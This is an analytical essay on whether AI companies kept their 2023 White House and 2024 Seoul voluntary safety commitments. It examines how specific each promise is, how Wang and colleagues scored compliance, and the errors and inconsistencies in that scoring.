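# Were Specific AI Safety Promises Better Kept? The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul Commitments

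## What did AI companies promise in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, most leading AI developers signed one or both of two sets of voluntary safety promises. The White House commitments are eight promises to the US government, which seven companies made in July 2023 and nine more made within about a year. The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, date from an international summit in May 2024 and have twenty signatories. Neither set is legally binding. Both mix promises that an outsider can check, such as publishing a document by a certain date, with promises to "prioritize" or "work toward" something. This makes them a fair test of the common claim that companies keep exact voluntary promises better than loose ones.

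### The White House commitments

By the summer of 2023 investors were pouring money into generative AI, software that produces text and images on request. The public was fascinated, and also worried about deception and disinformation, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). The Biden administration wanted something in place while it pressed Congress for laws. In May it called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on 21 July it announced that those four, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had agreed to eight commitments. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has two of them under the heading of safety, two under security and four under trust:

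1. Red-team models, with the company's own staff and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in cybersecurity and in defences against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.
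5. Develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether sound or images come from AI.
6. Report publicly what models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and copying them is, for most purposes, the same as copying the model.

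Each of the eight headings comes with a paragraph of explanation, and these paragraphs contain most of what an outsider could check. Under the fourth commitment, companies must set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, or add their AI systems to a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that they already run. Under the fifth, a watermark, or a record of origin attached to the file, should identify the service or model that made the content, and the company must also offer a tool for checking whether a given clip or picture came from its system. The default voices of AI assistants are exempt. Under the sixth, companies must publish a report with every significant new model within the text's scope, covering the safety evaluations, the important limitations, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial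 testing.

The companies promised a red-teaming regime, with independent experts, for major public releases. They named five areas to test: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models that use tools or control physical equipment; models that copy themselves; and societal harms such as discrimination. They also promised specific measures to protect model weights, all carried out inside the company. They would give access only to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment.

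The paragraph on information sharing is weaker than its heading suggests. Companies commit to setting up or joining a forum that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, so a company that joined one and then disclosed very little could plausibly claim to have kept its word. The last two commitments are even looser. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, and they agree to support work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. Almost any large technology company could probably point to some project under these headings.

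A second group signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, as the White House announced on 26 July 2024 in its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The September signatories agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which kept the same eight headings but added some qualifications. Companies now promised to share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and the list of risk areas for red-teaming applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The drafters also added a sentence to the preamble acknowledging that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI. They changed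 the standard for which models count, from the most powerful models in the industry to the company's own most powerful model. The allowance for different roles was sensible, since the signatories by then had very different businesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all sixteen companies, still finds some of the promises a poor fit, since a company that mostly does not develop models has few weights to protect.

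The White House also issued fact sheets, which state the promises more strongly than the commitments they summarise. According to one, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing their AI systems "before their release". The red-teaming promise in the commitments themselves covers only major releases of models within scope and has no explicit deadline. A reader who knew only the fact sheet would therefore judge the companies to have broken promises they had not made.

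### The Seoul commitments

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recounts that several companies agreed there to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the second summit, in Seoul.

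The Seoul commitments are narrower in subject than the White House commitments and mostly concern severe risks from frontier AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

In the opening paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, the signatories affirm that they will implement "current best practices". The eight practices listed repeat the eight White House headings almost word for word, but without the paragraphs that explained them. Companies agree to "incentivize" outsiders to report flaws, with no mention of bounties or prizes, and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, with no mention of watermarks. They also agree to report on their models' capabilities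 and limitations, but there is no list of what a report must contain. A company that signed only in Seoul therefore made the same eight promises in a vaguer form.

The opening also has the most concrete promise in either text, that each signatory will publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's public policy for assessing and limiting the gravest dangers of its models, such as help with building biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) traces the idea to METR itself, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and dates the first such policy to September 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one before the end of that year, so at least two signatories had already partly met the central Seoul promise when they made it. The UK government allowed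 for this in its press release for the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which says that companies will publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

What a framework should deal with follows from eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Under the first outcome, companies identify, assess and manage risks:

- I. They assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
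- II. They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company mitigates them, and they check whether a model has breached a threshold or is close to doing so.
- III. They explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds.
- IV. They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation suffices, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
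- V. They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is accountability inside the company:

- VI. They adhere to commitments I to V, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for the purpose.

The third outcome is transparency towards outsiders:

- VII. They publish information on how they are implementing commitments I to VI, and share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.
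- VIII. They explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The fourth commitment drew the most attention. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, singled out the promise to halt dangerous models for praise in the UK government's release, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the prospect of international "red lines". The promise is strict but oddly circular, because the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and judges whether its own mitigations have brought the risk back down. The drafters tried to limit this freedom in the second commitment, under which companies should take advice on their thresholds, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. However, these are things companies "should" do, while the main duties are things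 they "will" do.

Commitment VII also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company alone weighs the secrets against the benefit. Commitment VIII asks companies to explain how they involve outsiders, if they do, so a company that involves none could keep the promise by saying so.

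### Who signed which text

The sixteen original signatories in Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nine of them had already signed the White House text. Six of the other seven came from outside the United States: Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral from France. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due, the UK government added Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

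| Text signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a major American developer but never signed the White House commitments. The only basis for holding it to a promise about model reports or bug bounties is the short list in the opening of the Seoul text.

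### Enforcement and duration

Neither text sets a penalty for companies that break their commitments or creates a body to monitor them. The Associated Press reported on the day of the first announcement that some of the commitments called for outside scrutiny, but that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who heads the non-profit Common Sense Media, said in the same report that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

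There is no common reporting form either. The sixth White House commitment requires companies to report on their models, but not on whether they have kept the other seven commitments. Wang and colleagues regard this as a central flaw in the design, and propose that companies publish an account of what they did for each commitment six months after signing. The Seoul text comes closer, because commitment VII calls for public information on implementation and the safety framework is itself a kind of evidence. But signatories have no template to fill in, and no one is assigned to review the results and rule on them. Such a form is feasible. On the day the four late signatories joined, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting tool for a similar agreement, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and several Seoul signatories agreed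 to use it.

The remaining incentive for companies to keep their promises was reputation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That is a reasonable hope for safety frameworks, because anyone can check whether a company has published one on its website, but a much weaker one for the security of model weights, which is harder for outsiders to check.

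The governments involved presented voluntary promises as a precursor to law. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments. Companies intend the White House commitments to hold until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments do not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether this condition had been met.

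In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, in the White House's words, "built on" the White House commitments. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the commitments were separate and, as Wang and colleagues note, "were not undone" along with it. For a while it was less clear whether the companies still stood by them. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

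The Seoul commitments have no expiry condition. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give their reasons. A company can therefore rewrite or even loosen its safety framework and still claim to comply with the commitments.

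## How do you judge whether a promise is specific and whether it was kept?

Comparing exact promises with loose ones requires judging how specific each provision's wording is and whether the company did what it promised. A provision here is a clause that a company can keep or break on its own. Careful readers disagree about both judgements. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. The two gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreements largely to ambiguous wording and to how unevenly the companies document what they do.

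### Testing the wording

Five questions bring out how much the wording of a provision settles:

1. What act must the company perform?
2. Which models, systems or documents does the act concern?
3. How much is enough?
4. By what date must the company do it?
5. Who must receive the result?

The act matters most, because a promise to set up a bug bounty can be kept or broken even without a deadline. If the wording names only an aim, the company can never finish, and usually can't clearly fail either. It therefore makes sense to call a provision specific if its wording fixes the act, and open-ended if it doesn't. Answers to the other four questions make a specific provision stricter.

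The next step is to look for softeners, which can weaken an answer that looked firm. The White House text has several. Companies "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments, so the recipients are clear, but a company could work toward sharing for years and share nothing. They engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which lets each company decide when engagement is appropriate. They "commit generally" to a list of good causes, and "generally" removes any precision the list might have had. "Robust" is easier to miss because it sounds like a standard of quality, but it sets no level, so almost any company could call its own programme robust.

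A specific promise can still be hard for outsiders to check. The White House signatories promised to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it". That is fairly exact, and anyone who had a list of the people with access and their job descriptions could quickly check whether the promise was kept, but the list stays inside the company. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit on this point because its published policy described tools for managing access without specifically stating that the company restricts access to the weights, though it may well have done so.

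### Four clauses compared

The table applies the questions to three clauses from the White House commitments and one from the opening of the Seoul commitments.

| | AI in bug bounties | Insider-threat detection | Protecting children | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | White House, 4th commitment | White House, 3rd commitment | White House, 7th commitment | Seoul, opening |
| Act | Add AI systems to an existing bounty | Establish a detection programme | None | Publish a framework |
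| Object | "AI systems", without saying how many | Unreleased weights of models in scope | Children, in any setting | Severe risks of frontier AI |
| How much is enough | Not stated | As much protection as the company's most valuable secrets get | Not stated | Partly stated, in the numbered commitments |
| Date | None | None | None | The summit in France, February 2025 |
| Recipient | Outside researchers, by implication | None | None | The public |
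| Softeners | None | "Robust" | "Commit generally" | None on publication, some on content |
| Can outsiders check? | Usually, from the bounty's rules | Rarely | They can see activity, but it settles nothing | Yes |

The promise to publish a safety framework is the most specific of the four and the easiest to check, because you only have to see whether a company had one on its website when the Paris summit opened. People can still disagree about whether the content was adequate, since a company could meet the deadline by publishing a few pages of principles and calling them a safety framework.

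The bug bounty clause is also specific, but it lets companies either start a new scheme or extend an existing bounty to AI. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate questions, worth one point each. Adobe got one point of two for extending its existing bounty to Firefly, its image generator. That score seems wrong, because Adobe had done everything the clause's plain wording required. The clause also doesn't specify how much a company must pay or whom it must let in. The scorers accepted Anthropic's bounty for safety flaws, which was open by invitation only.

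Unlike most of the White House commitments, the insider-threat clause includes a benchmark. The programme must be consistent with the protection that a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". But each company sets its own benchmark, so one that guards its trade secrets carelessly could guard its model weights just as carelessly and still comply. An outsider would need to know how the company protects both to judge whether it kept the promise.

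The promise to protect children fails nearly every question, yet it's easy to find evidence that companies kept it. Adobe earned the point by scanning for known images of child abuse, Amazon by working with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual exploitation, and Anthropic by reporting abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. These are all worthwhile, but the text doesn't call for any one of them in particular. As Wang and colleagues point out, a company could protect children by stopping its models from producing abuse imagery or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, which have very little to do with each other. Earning the point is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

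### Four meanings of "kept"

When someone reports that a company kept a promise, they may mean that the company says it did, that the promised document or programme exists, that it has the required content, or that the company acts accordingly. Each of these takes more evidence than the one before it, and a good deal of the disagreement about voluntary commitments comes from people using different meanings of "kept".

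A company's own statement that it kept a promise is the easiest evidence to get, and sometimes outsiders just ask for it. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress under the White House commitments and an agreement on elections. An Amazon spokeswoman promised answers by the following Tuesday. Earlier that year, *MIT Technology Review* had put similar questions to the first seven signatories, and six replied. Asking can bring out facts that a company hasn't published, but the answer is still the company's own account.

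Anthropic has gone further than most companies by publishing a web page that tracks its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months and that the company's policy chief hoped it might lead to common standards. Wang and colleagues call the page a model for other companies, but add that it does not prove Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's.

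The page is useful, but less so for the White House commitments than that praise suggests. Anthropic groups its activities by theme and labels each group with the agreements it relates to, such as the Seoul commitments or the G7's code of conduct. Because the labels name whole agreements, a reader cannot trace a single clause to the action meant to fulfil it. In an early version of the page, Anthropic (2024) listed the 2023 White House commitments among eight agreements it had joined, but attached them to none of the activities described. Anthropic (2025) did the same in the August 2025 version. Even the company's bug bounties, the subject of the fourth White House commitment, had only the G7 label.

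The page's wording also needs careful reading. Anthropic introduces it as an account of how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but doesn't say which ones it has met. Although the page is a progress report, it hedges by describing risk assessment methods, including red-teaming, as techniques that "we may employ". The early version lists six measures under a heading on cybersecurity and insider threats, but none is a programme for detecting insider threats. The scorers did credit Anthropic with such a programme, based on evidence in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

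Companies can also change their own accounts at any time. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments from the page in early 2025, apparently without notice, but left a separate set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse in place. The 2023 commitments were back by August 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 update also includes archived versions for each half-year since the start of 2025, which makes such changes much easier to trace.

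Checking that a document or programme exists only requires finding it, but checking that it has the required content means reading it against the wording of the promise, and independent scorers and companies have disagreed over this second check. Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) responds to the fourth commitment by citing the company's bug bounty, in which it had invested more than $18.9 million. It describes the bounty as covering cybersecurity threats "across our technology offerings" but never specifies that Salesforce's AI systems are included, so Wang and colleagues refused the point. Salesforce could reply that its technology offerings include its AI, which may be true. But the White House clause is about AI systems in particular, so it seems fair to expect the company to show that they are covered, which it could have done with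 one sentence in the bounty's rules.

Meta and the scorers disagreed about what counted as information sharing. Meta claimed to have kept that commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted this material as public reporting, the subject of the sixth commitment, and gave credit for information sharing only where a company shared something it had not made public. Salesforce made much the same argument, citing more than 20 public articles on the ethical use of AI.

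The scorers added a condition, since the White House text doesn't require the shared information to be confidential. Their reading is still the better one, because if publishing a report were enough, the second commitment would add almost nothing to the sixth. The second commitment also covers attempts to get around safeguards, which companies have good reason to discuss in private. The added condition had little effect on Meta, which still received three of the four points for information sharing, probably because it had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers exchange information on risks.

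Salesforce also gave an odd answer to the commitment on watermarking and records of origin. It reported that its staff had completed over 350 ethics reviews of its AI products, which had led to more than 100 standard guardrails. Ethics reviews don't help anyone tell whether AI generated a picture. A reader who relied only on the company's claim of progress on all eight commitments would miss this mismatch.

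Whether a company follows its own document is the hardest thing to establish, and usually the most important. The best evidence is held by the company, its staff, and the auditors and outside testers it lets in. Anthropic mentions an external certificate for its AI management system, independent reviews of its risk reports, and an anonymous channel for employees to report possible violations of its safety framework. These are the right kinds of evidence, but a certificate for a management system may have little bearing on any one promise. Anthropic's description of the channel also gives no figures for how often employees have used it or what came of their reports.

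Wang and colleagues did not try to reach this level and used only material that companies had deliberately released. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. This makes the comparison fairer, but a company that publishes good policies and ignores them would score as well as one that follows them. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although, as the researchers note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Encryption also advances privacy, which appears in the same sentence of the White House commitments as protecting children. The text doesn't rank one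 above the other, so it's not obvious that Meta broke a commitment.

### When no evidence turns up

A score of zero from Wang and colleagues means their search found no public document good enough to earn the point, not that the company broke its promise. They read the main documents each company had published, then ran an automated web search for each question about each company and checked the links it returned, up to the end of 2024. They reviewed hundreds of documents but don't claim to have found everything, since companies take pages down or leave them several layers deep in their websites.

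A better search would only partly solve this. Only two of the eight White House commitments include a promise to publish information about what the company does. Under the first, companies disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, and under the sixth, they report on their models. A company could keep the other six and publish nothing about them. It may have good reason to, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. If it has shared information with a government or a competitor, it may not be free to say so. The researchers accept reasons like these, but argue that most companies could reveal more without weakening their security. At least one company met each of their criteria for model weights on public evidence. For instance, Anthropic and Palantir each earned a point for insider-threat detection in the table of scores, although the paper's text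 names only Anthropic.

Silence should count more heavily against a company when keeping the promise would probably have left public evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies kept a promise, and that those that broke it never publish anything suggesting they kept it. If 95% of the companies that kept it publish evidence, only about one in 21 silent companies kept it, so silence is strong evidence of a breach. If only 20% publish evidence, about 44% of silent companies kept it, which is close to the initial 50%, so silence is only weak evidence of a breach.

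A safety framework fits the first case, or goes beyond it, because the promise is to publish it. Insider-threat programmes are much nearer the second. Bug bounties are probably close to the first. The White House clause doesn't require companies to announce them, but a company that wants strangers to report flaws in its AI has to tell at least some of them that it will pay.

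## How well were the White House commitments kept overall?

By the end of 2024, the signatories could show publicly that they had kept about half of what they promised the White House. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies 256 of 480 possible points, with a mean score of 53.3% and a median of 50%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each scored above 70%, and the other eleven scored between about a third and two thirds. Apple scored low partly because it signed in late July 2024 and had only five months to produce evidence, while every other company had more than 15.

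Each of the 30 questions quotes part of the commitments. Each commitment has between two questions, for outside reporting of flaws, and seven, for public reporting. The researchers wrote the criteria for a "yes" as they scored and made them more precise where the two scorers disagreed. When a question concerned a particular model, they looked at one flagship model per company, such as o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft. For companies that mostly don't build models, they looked at a product instead, such as Palantir's AI platform.

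### Scores for the eight commitments

The table adds up the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Questions | Points earned | Average | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% | 2 |
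| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | 0 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% (17% without Palantir) | 1, by default |

The overall mean of 53.3% weights every question equally, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much as the reporting of flaws. If each commitment counts equally, the mean drops to 49%. Neither weighting is obviously right, because the White House never ranked the commitments, and a point for listing the uses a company forbids is surely worth less than a point for detecting a spy on its staff.

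Several of the averages also combine high scores for things companies would do anyway with low scores for things they might prefer to avoid. Public reporting is the clearest case. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The companies earned 86% of the points on the four questions about capabilities, limitations and uses, but 35% on the three about safety tests and societal risks, the same as for red-teaming.

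The average score for information sharing looks better than it should for a different reason. Every company earned one of the four points by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large body that the government set up to develop standards. Without that point, the average falls from 53% to under 38%. Most of what remains comes from membership of the Frontier Model Forum, which Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence that members exchange information about risks. They may well do so, but membership shows that they have a way to share information, and outsiders can't see how much they share. For sharing with governments, the scorers looked for a lasting arrangement that covers non-public information and found one only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

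One question that no company passed accounts for much of the low score for society's greatest challenges. Companies promised to help citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology", and the scorers required a sustained programme that covered all four. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities but not the other three topics. This seems too harsh, since a fund for AI education is an attempt to do what the clause describes, and few people would conclude from the wording of the announcement that OpenAI had broken its promise.

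### Points for promises that did not apply

The 92% for watermarks and records of origin needs the largest correction. Wang and colleagues counted only eight of the 16 companies as developers of models that make sound or images. They gave the other eight, including Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia, all four points because their flagship models produced neither, which treated a promise that didn't apply to them as kept. Amazon got one point the same way, because its Nova models made images and video but no sound. These default points account for 33 of the 59 points behind the 92%.

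The researchers therefore also give an average of 83.9% for the eight companies that did make such models, which is still the highest score for any commitment. (That figure fits 26 points out of 31, with Amazon's audio question left out.) Apple accounts for most of the shortfall, since it had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata but offered no evidence that it had started. Six of the other seven sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry body behind a widely used standard for recording where content came from, so they had a standard ready to adopt and a stake in its success.

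Not penalizing a company for having no image model is reasonable, but dropping the question would have been cleaner. The choice of flagship also matters more here than elsewhere. Microsoft's and Meta's flagships, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, are language models, so the scorers considered other products, such as Microsoft's synthetic voices. For Nvidia, they considered only the flagship and awarded the points by default.

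Points awarded by default also explain why Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and introduction and 22.9% in the results. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. In the table of scores, it has all three points, each awarded because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight out of 48, or 17%. Palantir's three points raise the total to eleven, or 23%.

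The lower figure is better because Palantir's points don't reflect any security measure. (Excluding Palantir gives 8 of 45, about 18%.) Giving Palantir points by default is also hard to reconcile with giving Scale AI three zeros, since Scale AI does much of its work on other developers' models. Palantir got its point for detecting insider threats by default, so only Anthropic earned that point on evidence.

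Scale AI's entry has a smaller error of the same kind. The table shows a point for sharing information with other companies, but according to the written justification, Scale earned no point because its partnerships are commercial. Correcting both entries lowers the overall mean from 53.3% to 52.5%. Wang and colleagues give the mean as 54% in the abstract of the conference version, which matches neither number.

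None of these errors changes the overall result much. Removing the questions that did not apply has a larger effect. The companies then earned 220 of 444 points, or just under 50%.

The 17% score for weight security doesn't prove that the companies guard their models badly. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell security services, and Nvidia and Salesforce offer tools for detecting insider threats. They got no points because they had not said publicly that they use such measures to protect their own models. It would be surprising if companies that sell this protection didn't use it themselves, but it is possible. Meta told the British government in 2023 that it intended to introduce such protections, but the scorers found no evidence that it had done so.

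### Where the scoring is uneven

The two scorers agreed on 76% of the answers, which is only roughly halfway between chance and complete agreement, since two people who each said "yes" to a random half of the questions would agree about half the time. Another team might have settled a fair number of the 117 disputed answers differently.

Some of the justifications are hard to reconcile. For outside red-teaming, the criteria call for a structured exercise and a description of what the testers did. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI met these criteria by joining a shared 2023 event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM hired an outside firm to attack its Granite models but received no credit because it did not describe how the firm worked. IBM's arrangement looks closer than the shared event to the regime with independent experts that the companies promised.

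Amazon also got a zero for external red-teaming, and the scorers wrote that they had found no relevant evidence. Later in the same list, they deny Amazon a point for publishing test results because it reports using "internal, and external red teaming mechanisms but not the results". So they had found some evidence of external red-teaming. Perhaps it was too thin to earn the point, but the reason they gave was that they had found none.

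The scoring was also inconsistent on whether companies disclosed their models' limitations. Cohere earned the point by stating which languages its model supports, and Google earned it with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI did not, because the system card for o1 (the report published with the model on its abilities and safety tests) described safety problems without giving a comprehensive account of limitations. OpenAI missed only five points, and it would have earned this one under the standard applied to Cohere.

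In other places the criteria go further than the promise. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but got no credit because they included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House text commits companies to reporting the evaluations they conducted, including those of dangerous capabilities where publishing them is responsible. A company that never tested for weapons risks may have broken its promise on red-teaming, but it is less clear that it broke its promise on reporting.

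Some of these problems raise the scores and others lower them, so it's hard to say whether the average is too high or too low. Differences of a few points between companies or commitments mean very little. But the gaps between OpenAI and Apple, and between watermarks and weight security, are too large for a few disputed answers to explain.

A more basic limit is that companies could earn points for things they were doing before they promised anything. Meta's two points under society's greatest challenges rest on pages from 2022, one about AI and the climate and the other about a course it built with Georgia Tech. The evidence for Salesforce's point on protecting children is a 2019 page about its part in a task force. The points are fair because the text doesn't require new projects. But a score of 53% measures how far the companies' conduct matched the promises, and the promises may have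 changed that conduct much less. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and want the progress reports they propose to show what companies did because of the promises.

### What other reviewers found

Melissa Heikkilä reviewed the first seven signatories for *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024, a year after they signed. She found some welcome progress "with big caveats", according to the Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* Companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

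Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, and they do on watermarks, information sharing and the reporting of flaws. The agreement is less clear on red-teaming and public reporting. Heikkilä found technical progress on red-teaming and less evidence of progress on public reporting, but in the scores, the seven companies she covered average 57% for red-teaming and 76% for public reporting. The mix of questions under public reporting probably explains the difference. The companies also average 57% on the three questions about safety tests and societal risks, which suggests that much of their higher score for reporting comes from describing their products.

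Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI and democracy at the University of Michigan, gave Heikkilä a much harsher verdict. Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, reported that she thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI. Her view is compatible with a fairly good record on the commitments. The eight commitments require companies to test, report, research and invest, but none requires a model to be safe, so a company could keep them all and still release a dangerous model.

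Another anniversary review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often with weak implementation. This can be consistent with the average near 50% that Wang and colleagues found, because the two assessments used different standards. Stein-Perlman asked whether a company's actions could satisfy the commitments' vague wording, while Wang and colleagues required public evidence that met their own, more exact criteria.

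Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models can copy themselves, a risk on the White House list. Wang and colleagues later denied both companies the point for covering all the listed risks, partly for the same reason. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which is relevant because they could be a precursor of self-replication, but the commitments call for testing self-replication itself.

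Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the company's models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. Wang and colleagues cited an OpenAI page from 2023, so a later change in the rules does not obviously explain the contradiction.

Transformer also drew on evidence that the scorers had ruled out. It cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week, and quoted a whistleblower from the company who said, "We basically failed at the process." Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they relied on the company's own documents and looked at a different model, o1. Both accounts may be accurate, because a system card can show that a company tested for every risk on the list without revealing how much time the testers had. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group,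 complained that outsiders knew companies did red-teaming, but not exactly what they tested for or what they found.

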